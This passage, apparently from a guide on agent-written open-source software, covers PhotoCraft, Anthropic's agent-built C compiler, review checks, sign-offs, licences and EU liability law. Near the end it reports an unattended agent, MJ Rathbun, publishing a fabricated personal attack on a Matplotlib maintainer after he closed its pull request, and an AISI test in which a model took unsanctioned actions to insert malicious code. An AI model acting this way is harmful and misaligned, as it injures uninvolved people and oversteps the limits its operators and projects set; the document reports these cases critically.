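People who tried the apps had mixed experiences. In Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), Ernie Smith found them fast and familiar and was editing an image within minutes. The colour pickers and smaller menus were rough, and DesignCraft, the copy of InDesign, didn't detect Smith's fonts until an update that had come out minutes earlier. Smith could imagine making a zine with DesignCraft. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* reported "some big problems". In *Testing LightCraft* (2026), Brennan, a fairly experienced Lightroom user, found by the end of November that LightCraft's editing features were very similar to Lightroom's and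 that it exported quickly, but didn't know the project's long-term plans.

### What the repository study found

Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, researchers at two German universities, followed the first 13 apps until 13 November. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026), an article that an AI model drafted and a person edited, summarises their December study.

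Within six weeks, the seven launch apps averaged about half a million lines of code, including tests, and about 300 commit authors. Sobania and Briesch compared them with 70 older GitHub projects, the ten most-starred for each year from 2014 to 2020, which took about three years to attract as many authors. Publicity probably explains much of the difference. After Ars Technica, Gizmodo and other outlets covered ArtCraft in October, outside activity rose within four days from 500 to about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day.

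The study counted a commit as agent work if it had one of four traces:

- an agent in a co-author line
- an agent as the commit's author
- a "Generated with" note
- a branch name in an agent's usual style, such as `claude/` or `codex/`.

A pull request counted as agent work if it had at least one such commit, or if its branch name or description pointed to an agent. The method misses agents that leave no trace, so Sobania and Briesch treat every share of agent work as a lower bound.

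ArtCraft's core team had agents generate almost all of the initial code, yet by 12 October nearly all of the team's contributions to the launch apps had no trace of an agent. The team may have started writing code by hand, or somebody may have changed a setting. A user who looked only at the latest commits could easily conclude that people write PhotoCraft.

Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of all commits and pull requests, up to twice the initial share in the older projects. Sobania and Briesch think this suggests that code generated by agents needs more repair. That's plausible, but their method may exaggerate the difference. They identified fixes partly by looking for pull request titles that begin with "fix:", and then counted every commit in those pull requests as a fix. If ArtCraft's contributors label their work more consistently than developers did in 2014, the method will find more of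 their fixes. A project that suddenly gains many users also gets reports of bugs that might otherwise go unnoticed.

The study can't show who repaired the bugs, because it doesn't separate the core team's fixes from outsiders' fixes, or commits with agent traces from commits without them. Sobania and Briesch suggest that the more complex fixes needed people, but agents may have written many of those too. In the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the agent that wrote a change usually wrote the later fix too.

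The study doesn't cover review. Its growth curves count pull requests opened, not merged, and it doesn't report how many reviewers there were or how many pull requests they rejected. For a user this is the biggest gap, since having 300 commit authors is reassuring only if somebody checks their work.

### Anthropic's C compiler

ArtCraft's commits don't show whether its agents ran with permission prompts. That information is public for Anthropic's C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how he had 16 agents write the compiler in Rust over about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

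Each agent ran in its own container, without internet access and with Claude Code's bypass flag on. When a session ended, a loop started the next one. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged the other agents' changes with its own and uploaded the result. No person assigned the tasks or approved the merges.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests instead. The agents had established compiler test suites and the source code of real programs to compile. They could also compare results with GCC, a widely used compiler developed since the 1980s. This became essential when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC compile a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had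 to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

The resulting compiler was about 100,000 lines long. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC.

Carlini also reported the new compiler's limitations and did not consider it a replacement for a real compiler. On ordinary PC processors, it still needed GCC for a small part of the kernel's start-up code. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

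The agents used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a repeat today would probably get further. Willison (2026) describes a more recent project on a similar scale, an official AWS emulator that lets developers test against a local copy of Amazon's cloud services. A large swarm of agents made 29,684 commits in the project's first three weeks.

### Why copying makes the job easier

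All of these projects copy something that already exists. The agents therefore didn't have to work out what the program should do, and they had something to check their results against.

The compiler is the clearest example because the C language has a written standard, and if GCC and the new compiler produce programs that behave differently, one of them is probably wrong. PhotoCraft is harder to check, since an automatic test can more easily tell whether a program prints the correct number than whether a blur looks right. Even so, Adobe's designers decided long ago how layers and masks should behave. PhotoCraft's rules divide the copying between agents. An agent that operates a proprietary program may only write a description of how it behaves, and an agent that writes code must not operate that program.

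Most new software has no such model. In the bank-statement library from the review example, an unattended agent would have to guess how to handle an amount like "40.00 EUR", and it would base its tests on the same guess.

The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can build something large without permission prompts when they have strong external tests. It is much weaker evidence about an original accounting program whose agent wrote all the tests. ArtCraft is weaker evidence than the compiler, even for copies of existing software, because its developer doesn't consider it ready.

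### A check in six steps

The quickest checks come first. Someone who only wants to try a program can stop after the third, but anyone whose work or customers will depend on it should do all six.

1. Read what the disclosure says about review. A useful one names the parts that a person has read. The documentation of *ag-psd*, a Rust library for reading and writing Photoshop files, explains that Claude wrote nearly all of it and that it has "not been hand-audited line by line". A developer can plan around that. If the README mentions only a tool or a review badge, assume that nobody has read the code.

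2. Find out who can merge and release. Open the last ten merged pull requests and see who merged each one, and whether a person other than the author approved it. Then look at who published the latest release. If an agent can do both without a person, one bad run can reach every user with the next update.

3. See whether the tests come from outside the agent. Good sources are an official test suite, another program's output, or real files from users. The ag-psd library, for example, uses the test files of the older library it copies. The number of tests means little, as ArtCraft had 30,928 test functions after 12 days. Users should add their own test by trying the program on copies of their files.

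4. Look at how the project answers security reports. There should be a private way to report a flaw, and past reports should show how long users waited for a fixed release. No past reports may only mean that nobody has looked. This check matters most for programs that open strangers' files or accept connections from the internet.

5. Follow the fixes over several releases. Look for bugs that come back and for features that worked in one release and broke in the next. A fall in both is a better sign than a fall in the number of open reports, which an agent can close in bulk.

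6. Ask whether someone could take over the code. Download it, build it, run all the tests and try one small change. If that takes a competent developer more than a day, the project depends heavily on whoever runs it now.

The share of commits that fix bugs can mislead at step 5. Suppose a project makes 1,000 commits in October and 600 in November, and 300 in each month are bug fixes. The share rises from 30% to 50% only because the project added fewer features.

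At step 6, it's normal for a project to depend on a few people. In a census of the most-used open-source projects, cited in Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026), four or fewer developers made 80% of the commits in 64% of projects. But those developers usually know their code. If nobody has read an agent-built project's code, its maintainer may know little more about it than a newcomer.

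One reply is that a newcomer could also use an agent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own.

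On average, the agents solved later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. This modest drop grew to 14.0 points when the code also had to pass all the earlier tests. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed some of those tests, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from such a state ended with every test passing. Before relying on an agent to take over, a developer should run the full test suite on the current version. If it already fails, an agent that adds the next feature will probably leave the old faults in place.

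### PhotoCraft put through the check

The table applies the six steps to PhotoCraft as it stood in early December 2026.

| Check | PhotoCraft | Hobby use | Critical use |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Review | Open about its origins. A badge names CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, but the README doesn't explain what it checked | Acceptable | Fails |
| Merging and releases | Only people with write access can merge. Agents must ask their operator first | Acceptable | Unclear |
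| Outside tests | 134 of 135 real Photoshop files survived opening and saving | Good | Partial |
| Security reports | Ten weeks old, so it has no long record | Acceptable for one's own files | Fails |
| Fixes | 30% to 40% of commits and pull requests across the suite | Expect faults | Fails for now |
| Takeover | About 900,000 lines in November, with many contributors | Matters little | Doubtful |

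The merge rule is stricter than the suite's October instructions, which required agents to consult a person about only a few subjects. PhotoCraft's agents must now ask before any step that a new commit can't undo, which under the rule includes merging and approving. This is an improvement, but the rule is an instruction in a text file, so an agent whose operator has write access could ignore it unless the repository's settings also enforce it.

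The file test is the best evidence in PhotoCraft's favour. ArtCraft reports that 134 of 135 real-world files came out identical, byte for byte, after PhotoCraft opened and saved them. Real files make a better test than ones an agent invents. If these 135 were a random sample, the estimated failure rate would be 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 4%. A designer with 500 old files could expect about 4 failures, and perhaps as many as 20. But the test doesn't show that PhotoCraft displays a file correctly or saves it correctly after an edit, because a program could pass by writing back unchanged the parts it can't interpret.

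The project could be hard to take over even though it has many contributors. In *Freie KI-Nachbauten*, Cornelißen (2026) counted 310 contributors and more than 10,000 forks after two weeks. He writes that many people supply code while one person decides, and that a fork is easy to make but can't keep up with the original. If Thomas lost interest, somebody would have to choose among thousands of copies and take on 900,000 lines that probably no one person has read.

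PhotoCraft is worth using for a hobby. A person making a poster or opening old Photoshop files can see most faults, and the worst outcome is usually a lost evening. They should work on copies, export finished pictures to a common format such as PNG, and avoid files from strangers. Keeping the installer of a working version also makes sense, since a new release may break something.

PhotoCraft isn't ready for critical work yet. It is an early alpha that its developer calls far from ready, so a print shop handling customers' files on deadline can't rely on it. The shop could run PhotoCraft beside Photoshop for a few months and compare the printed results, which would take staff time but wouldn't put orders at risk. It could reconsider once PhotoCraft has a stable release, named people who review changes before they are merged, and several updates in a row that still handle the shop's own test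 files correctly.

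## Who answers for code that nobody read

When people ask who is responsible for a program's failure, they may want to know who caused the fault, who has to explain it, who has to repair it, or who is legally liable for the damage. If a programmer wrote the code by hand, the first three are often the same person. After a coding agent runs unattended, the person who submits its code may know no more about that code than its users do.

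Suppose the maintainers of the bank-statement library had merged the agent's fix that skips any amount it can't read. A company builds the library into an accounting app, and the treasurer of a sports club uses the app to add up the members' payments. The app reports a total of 50.00 instead of 1,300.00. The club cancels a booking it could have afforded and loses a deposit of 200.

| | Caused the fault? | Must explain it? | Must repair it? | Legally liable? |
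| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Operator | Yes, by submitting the result unread | Yes: why the code skips amounts | Only after a promise, or under a project's rules | Possibly, if a court finds negligence |
| Maintainer | Partly, by merging it | Yes: why the project accepted it | Usually no legal duty | Unlikely for a volunteer |
| Agent's maker | Partly, through its model | Only how the agent and its settings work | Can improve the agent, not the library | Depends on its terms and national law |
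| User (the app company) | Partly, by shipping it untested | Yes, to its customers | Yes, in its own app | The likeliest of the four |

The maintainer did less than the operator to cause the fault but will probably end up repairing it, because only maintainers can release a new version of the library. The company has more reason to pay for the repair, and the licence lets it fix its own copy. The treasurer, also a user, could have caught the fault only by adding up the payments by hand.

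The agent isn't in the table because it can't compensate anybody, even though it wrote the code. If someone asks it a month later why it skipped those amounts, it will generate a new explanation from the code, and that explanation may not match what happened during the run. If the operator kept a log of the run, the log is better evidence.

### What a sign-off certifies

Many projects ask contributors for a sign-off, a line at the end of the commit message that reads `Signed-off-by:` followed by their name and email address. The line certifies that the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a text of four short clauses, applies to the contribution. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, kernel developers introduced the certificate in the early 2000s, when the company SCO Group claimed that Linux contained SCO's code without permission.

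- **Clause (a)** is for the contributor's own work. They created it "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file.
- **Clause (b)** is for work based on earlier code. To the best of the contributor's knowledge, that code has a suitable open-source licence, which gives them the right to submit it with changes.
- **Clause (c)** is for code that another person gave the contributor, who passes it on unmodified. The other person must have certified (a), (b) or (c).
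- **Clause (d)** is about the record. The contributor agrees that the contribution and their personal information, including the sign-off, stay public indefinitely.

Clause (d) always applies, along with at least one of the other three. The contributor doesn't have to say which.

An operator who wants to sign off the `parse()` fix without having read it can't rely on clause (c), because an agent isn't a person who can certify anything. Clause (a) is doubtful, since the operator wrote only the task. Clause (b) fits better, because the agent changed existing code whose licence the operator knows. But the operator can't tell whether the new lines resemble somebody else's code from the model's training data.

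Reading the diff wouldn't remove doubt about the code's origin, because a person can read every line of a function without recognising it as a copy. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) doesn't mention reading, testing or understanding the code. Contributors who sign it also don't promise that the code works or that they will repair it. The Linux Foundation describes the DCO as a one-way statement, not a contract.

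Someone who hasn't read the code can therefore truthfully sign off on it if they have good grounds to believe they have the right to submit it. Those grounds are decent for six ordinary lines in a project with a known licence but much weaker for 5,000 new lines, where searching for copied code would support the sign-off more than reading the code through.

The project behind QEMU, a program that emulates computers, took a stricter view. A 2025 change to its *docs* stated that contributors must fully understand the copyright and licence status of their code to satisfy the DCO, and the project declined AI-generated contributions. This standard goes beyond the "best of my knowledge" wording in clause (b), and plenty of handwritten code would fail it too. A revision of *docs/devel* proposed in May 2026 would have allowed AI for mechanical changes and for bug fixes of about 20 lines, where copying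 is less of a worry.

The sign-off also has a practical weakness, because an agent can add the line with Git's `-s` flag as easily as a person can. The operator's name then appears under a statement the operator never made, and a bot that only checks for the line will accept it. Operators should tell the agent to commit without the flag. After reading the change, they can add the line to the latest commit themselves with `git commit --amend --signoff`.

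### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel project adds the duties that the DCO leaves out. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a sign-off, because "only humans can legally certify" the DCO. The person who submits the code must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Signing off AI-generated kernel code without reading it therefore breaks the project's rule, even if every statement in the DCO is true.

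The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also expects contributors "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". Anyone who can't do that shouldn't submit the change, and if they do, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. If a few prompts produced most of the code, the contributor should include the prompts. Individual maintainers can choose to handle such a patch like any other, ask for extra testing, review it later than human work or refuse it outright.

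An assistant that finds and fixes a bug has to report anything it couldn't build, test or reproduce. It must never send the patch itself. A person has to decide to submit it, a step that fully autonomous agents skip.

These duties go back to a meeting of kernel maintainers in 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that human accountability was non-negotiable there and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. The maintainers also wanted contributors to disclose their tools. The Linux kernel documentation still required this in September 2026, through an `Assisted-by: LLM` trailer, but a copy from 5 November no longer mentions the trailer.

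The trailer hadn't worked well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a recent development version had one, although developers believe AI use is much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Torvalds objected to any rule against particular tools and wanted developers to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the Linux news site LWN that this information should go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

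The kernel dropped the label but still holds contributors responsible for their patches. A contributor who can't answer questions about their patch has broken a rule. In the July 2026 *Documentation* thread on LKML, the kernel's mailing list, one developer proposed a stricter rule that would forbid sending AI output as it is and require a person to have written the patch or "reviewed and modified" it. The current documentation doesn't require modification, which seems right because a careful reader sometimes finds nothing to change.

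### Rules that name a responsible person

Other projects have similar clauses. Hora and colleagues found that 122 of the 281 AI policies they studied (43.4%) hold the human contributor accountable. The other 159 don't mention accountability. Mastodon, a social network, calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". Oracle's GraalVM, a system for running programs, holds the contributor responsible for the whole change, including any part that AI helped write.

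A contributor can accept responsibility for code without understanding it. Far more policies require a high level of human involvement than assign accountability. By contrast, under the policy of the browser extension gemini-voyager, contributors don't need to fully understand every line their agent generates. Maintainers with such a policy can still require contributors to fix their code, but can't expect them to explain much of it.

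Hora and colleagues counted a clause if it used terms such as accountability, ownership or responsibility. The clauses they quote don't specify what the contributor has to do if a fault appears six months after the merge. Maintainers who expect repairs should write that down, for example by asking contributors to answer bug reports about their change for 90 days. They can't force a volunteer to comply, but they can decline that person's next pull request.

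Words like "sole party" also overstate what a policy can do. A contributor can propose the bank-statement fix, but only a maintainer can put it into a release. The *AI Policy* of GCC, a compiler project, reflects this division. A person who understands the change must submit it, a person must decide to include it, and a language model may not commit code to the repository. Under this policy, the contributor and the maintainer each answer for a separate decision.

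Maintainers reasonably want to limit their share of the responsibility. Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, proposed wording for QEMU under which the maintainer who approves an AI-generated contribution isn't responsible for its copyright or licence status beyond what the DCO requires. Maintainers can't trace where a model's code came from, but the proposed wording doesn't excuse them from testing whether it works.

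### Can anyone answer for code they haven't read?

Some critics of YOLO mode would say that responsibility for code that nobody read is meaningless, even if a project promises it in a policy or README. Their argument has three premises.

1. To answer for code, a person must be able to explain what it does and why.
2. Nobody can explain code that they haven't read.
3. Nobody has read this code.

It would follow that nobody can answer for it.

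One objection is that maintainers already ship code they only partly know. A typical program depends on packages that its developers have never opened, and the maintainer of an old project inherits files from people who left years ago. Clause (c) of the DCO exists because people pass on each other's work. Somebody once read each of those files, however, whereas nobody has ever read the agent's. That difference matters less when the original author has left or has forgotten the details, because today's maintainer then has to work out the code from the beginning anyway.

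They do that by reading the code when a bug report arrives, and the operator of an agent can do the same. The second premise is therefore true only until somebody reads the code. How much the delay matters depends on the fault. Users can wait a week while the operator finds out why a menu has the wrong colour, but they can't wait that long if attackers are already using a security flaw.

A person can also know how a program behaves without having read its code. Carlini didn't approve the merges in Anthropic's C compiler but could still describe its limitations. Such a description helps users understand much of what the program does, but it doesn't explain to maintainers why the code is structured the way it is.

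The first premise is even weaker, because explaining something is only one way to answer for it. A shop that sells a faulty kettle has to replace it, even though nobody in the shop designed it. Similarly, an author can promise to repair a program without having read it, and users can hold them to that promise.

The promise is useful only if the author can keep it. In the projects that Xia and Miller followed, bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days. At that rate, a 20,000-line program's author would have to correct about 800 lines in the first six months, in code they had never read. An agent can do much of this work, but Pan and colleagues found that agents did worse at later tasks when they built on their own earlier changes. An author with a full-time job should probably promise to fix one kind of fault, such as wrong totals, rather than everything.

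Taken literally, the argument that people can answer only for code they have read would also reward carelessness, because an operator could avoid all responsibility by reading none of it. An operator who chooses not to read the code is responsible for that choice and its consequences.

The argument does hold for explanations during review. A maintainer who asks why the function skips an amount needs an answer before merging, and an operator who hasn't read the code can't give one. Projects like the Linux kernel are right to refuse such contributions. But the argument doesn't rule out people publishing unread programs of their own, provided they say that they haven't read the code and can keep any promises they make about repairs.

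### "Evaluate it yourself"

Developers of such programs often add a notice that users should evaluate the code themselves, as Knorke's maintainer did. This can be an honest warning, since someone who learns that nobody has audited an app can keep private files out of it or wait for a later version. Without the notice, they might assume that an app in an official store had passed a security check.

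The same notice can also make users responsible for evaluating the code, which most of them can't do. If the author hasn't evaluated it either, telling users to "evaluate it yourself" appears to give them a choice but leaves them with the risk.

A practical way to tell whether a notice warns users or transfers responsibility to them is to look at what the author still does. In the model README for the bank-statement program, the author asks users to evaluate the program but also lists their own checks and the repairs they plan. If an author asks for the same evaluation without saying what they checked, users don't know where to start.

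No notice excuses an author from disclosing known faults. If someone reports that the program drops large payments, the author should warn other users, even without having promised to fix anything. Only the author can add this warning to the README, and one sentence is enough.

An author can still decline the duty to repair, as long as the notice says so plainly. People who publish free software owe strangers very little of their time.

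### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A notice works only for people who choose to use the program. In February 2026, an agent harmed someone who had not chosen to use it, and for days nobody knew who was running it.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and have it act on the internet with little oversight. It opened a pull request to Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. Willison writes that the request responded to an issue the project had labelled "Good first issue", about a minor performance improvement. Matplotlib requires a person in the loop who can show that they understand any new code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request as a matter of routine.

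The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the pull request. Shambaugh describes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information and presented invented details as facts. It attributed the rejection to prejudice and fear of competition: "It's insecurity, plain and simple." In a second post, it advised others to "fight back". The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

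Shambaugh then collected the account's GitHub activity. A follow-up on The Shamblog describes activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this period, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects afterwards.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and, in a statement quoted at length on The Shamblog, called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The agent was also told to blog about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of answering messages. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". According to The Decoder,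 the operator denies having ordered the post or read it beforehand, and has apologised. The statement doesn't explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

The operator also published the file that described the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" and not to be an "asshole". It contained no tricks to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

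Outsiders can't check this account, because the operator is anonymous and hasn't released full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. The regular activity through the night fits the first explanation best, but it doesn't rule out the second, since the operator could have sent a message at any point during those 59 hours.

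In all three cases, the person behind the account has to answer for the attack, because they either wrote it, approved it, or gave an agent a public blog and told it not to ask for approval. How likely each case is affects how much to blame them. Ordering a personal attack is worse than neglecting an experiment, but the harm to Shambaugh is the same.

One argument against holding the operator responsible, posted from the agent's own account, was that a boss can correct or dismiss a human employee, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions, and that this operator gave guidance only after the attack. The argument is poor because an operator can stop the agent, revoke its accounts or require approval before it publishes anything. That is much more control than a boss has over an employee, and this operator used very little of it.

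The case also shows a limit of the precautions for unattended runs. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data, but nothing protected other people from what the agent published. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

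Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce this. Projects can't identify agents or trace them to their operators with sign-offs alone, because Git accepts any name and email address. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent is no longer active on GitHub.

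By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its own account in August 2026 of a test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the test.

### What open-source licences disclaim

Most open-source licences contain a warranty disclaimer, which is meant to free the authors from legal responsibility for faults. Under the MIT License, the software comes "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", and the authors aren't liable for any claim or damages. The Apache License 2.0 makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the work, so making users evaluate software themselves was a standard legal term long before coding agents. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, "you assume the cost of all necessary servicing,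 repair or correction" if the program proves defective.

None of these licences treats code differently if nobody has read it. Under any of them, the sports club would have little chance of recovering its 200 from the library's authors.

The GPL's disclaimers apply only as far as the law permits, and the Apache License makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. Whether publishing unread code could count as gross negligence depends on the country, the program and what the author told users. An author who writes that nobody has checked the code is in a better position than one who calls it "production-ready". A licence also doesn't bind people who never used the software, so a disclaimer in MJ Rathbun's code would not have been a defence against a complaint from Shambaugh about the blog post.

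A company that sells an accounting app built on an open-source library can't use the library's liability disclaimer against its own customers. It has its own contract with them, and consumer law often limits how much liability that contract can exclude.

### Copyright in machine-written code

In the United States, copyright protects only what a person has created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office's guidance, which LPAR quotes, lets people who use AI "claim copyright protection for their own contributions to that work" and for how they selected and arranged the material. The Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author, at least with the technology available then.

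The developer behind the bank-statement program in the model README wrote only the tasks and the statement. They probably have copyright in the statement, but perhaps in none of the code. Reading one file, `src/amounts.py`, doesn't change that, because checking a text isn't the same as writing it. Rewriting half of the file might, although no court has said exactly how much rewriting is enough.

This weakens the project's licence, because its conditions depend on copyright. The project loses little under the MIT License, which only requires users to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The GPL also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code, and a company might ignore that condition for parts that nobody owns.

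LPAR overstates the risk when it argues that the kernel's decision to drop the `Assisted-by` trailer will make the GPL unenforceable for Linux because nobody will be able to tell which parts a person wrote. Linux contains decades of code from before language models, and a company can't ship a working kernel without it. The risk is much more serious for a new project that agents wrote almost entirely. Its author should keep a record of their own edits, which they would need in a dispute.

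Code that the operator doesn't own may still belong to someone else. If a model has reproduced a protected function, anyone who copies or distributes it without permission can infringe the copyright, even unknowingly. Under US law, not knowing can lower the damages but doesn't excuse the infringement. A truthful sign-off shows that the contributor believed they had the right to submit the code, but it doesn't protect them or the project from a claim.

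### The European Union's rules

Two recent EU laws put more responsibility on companies that sell software, and both largely exempt volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives people a right to compensation for harm from defective products, which now expressly include software.

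| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who has duties | Mainly manufacturers; also importers, distributors and open-source stewards | Mainly manufacturers, including makers of components |
| Open-source exemption | Free software supplied outside a commercial activity | Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Key dates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | National laws due by 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date |

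Giving a program away for free isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an author may still be acting commercially if they charge for support at a profit or use the free program to sell another service. Accepting donations doesn't count as commercial activity if the author isn't trying to make a profit. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the act, and this includes the operator who sent the bank-statement fix.

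Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects used by businesses can count as "open-source software stewards". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the act exempts them from fines.

Under the act, the company with the accounting app is a manufacturer. From December 2027, it will have to check the components it builds into the app, including free ones, and handle security flaws for as long as it supports the app, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in the library, it has to tell the library's maintainers. It already has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its app. But a wrong total usually isn't a security flaw, so the act wouldn't help the sports club.

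The Product Liability Directive goes further because it doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, and courts can presume some of this in difficult cases. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by contract or by saying that nobody read the code. If a free component caused the damage, the company that built it into a commercial product is liable, not the volunteer who wrote it.

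The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, and property or data used only for work. The club couldn't use it to recover the deposit, and a print shop couldn't use it to claim for 5,000 spoiled copies. A family might have a claim if a commercial app erased their photos, and so might someone whose private files were deleted by a commercial coding agent. A court could reduce that person's compensation if they had switched off the agent's safety checks against its maker's advice.

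An author can also lose the exemption later. If the person who published the bank-statement program starts selling a version of it with paid support in 2028, they become a manufacturer with duties under both laws for a product that includes the 14 files nobody has read.
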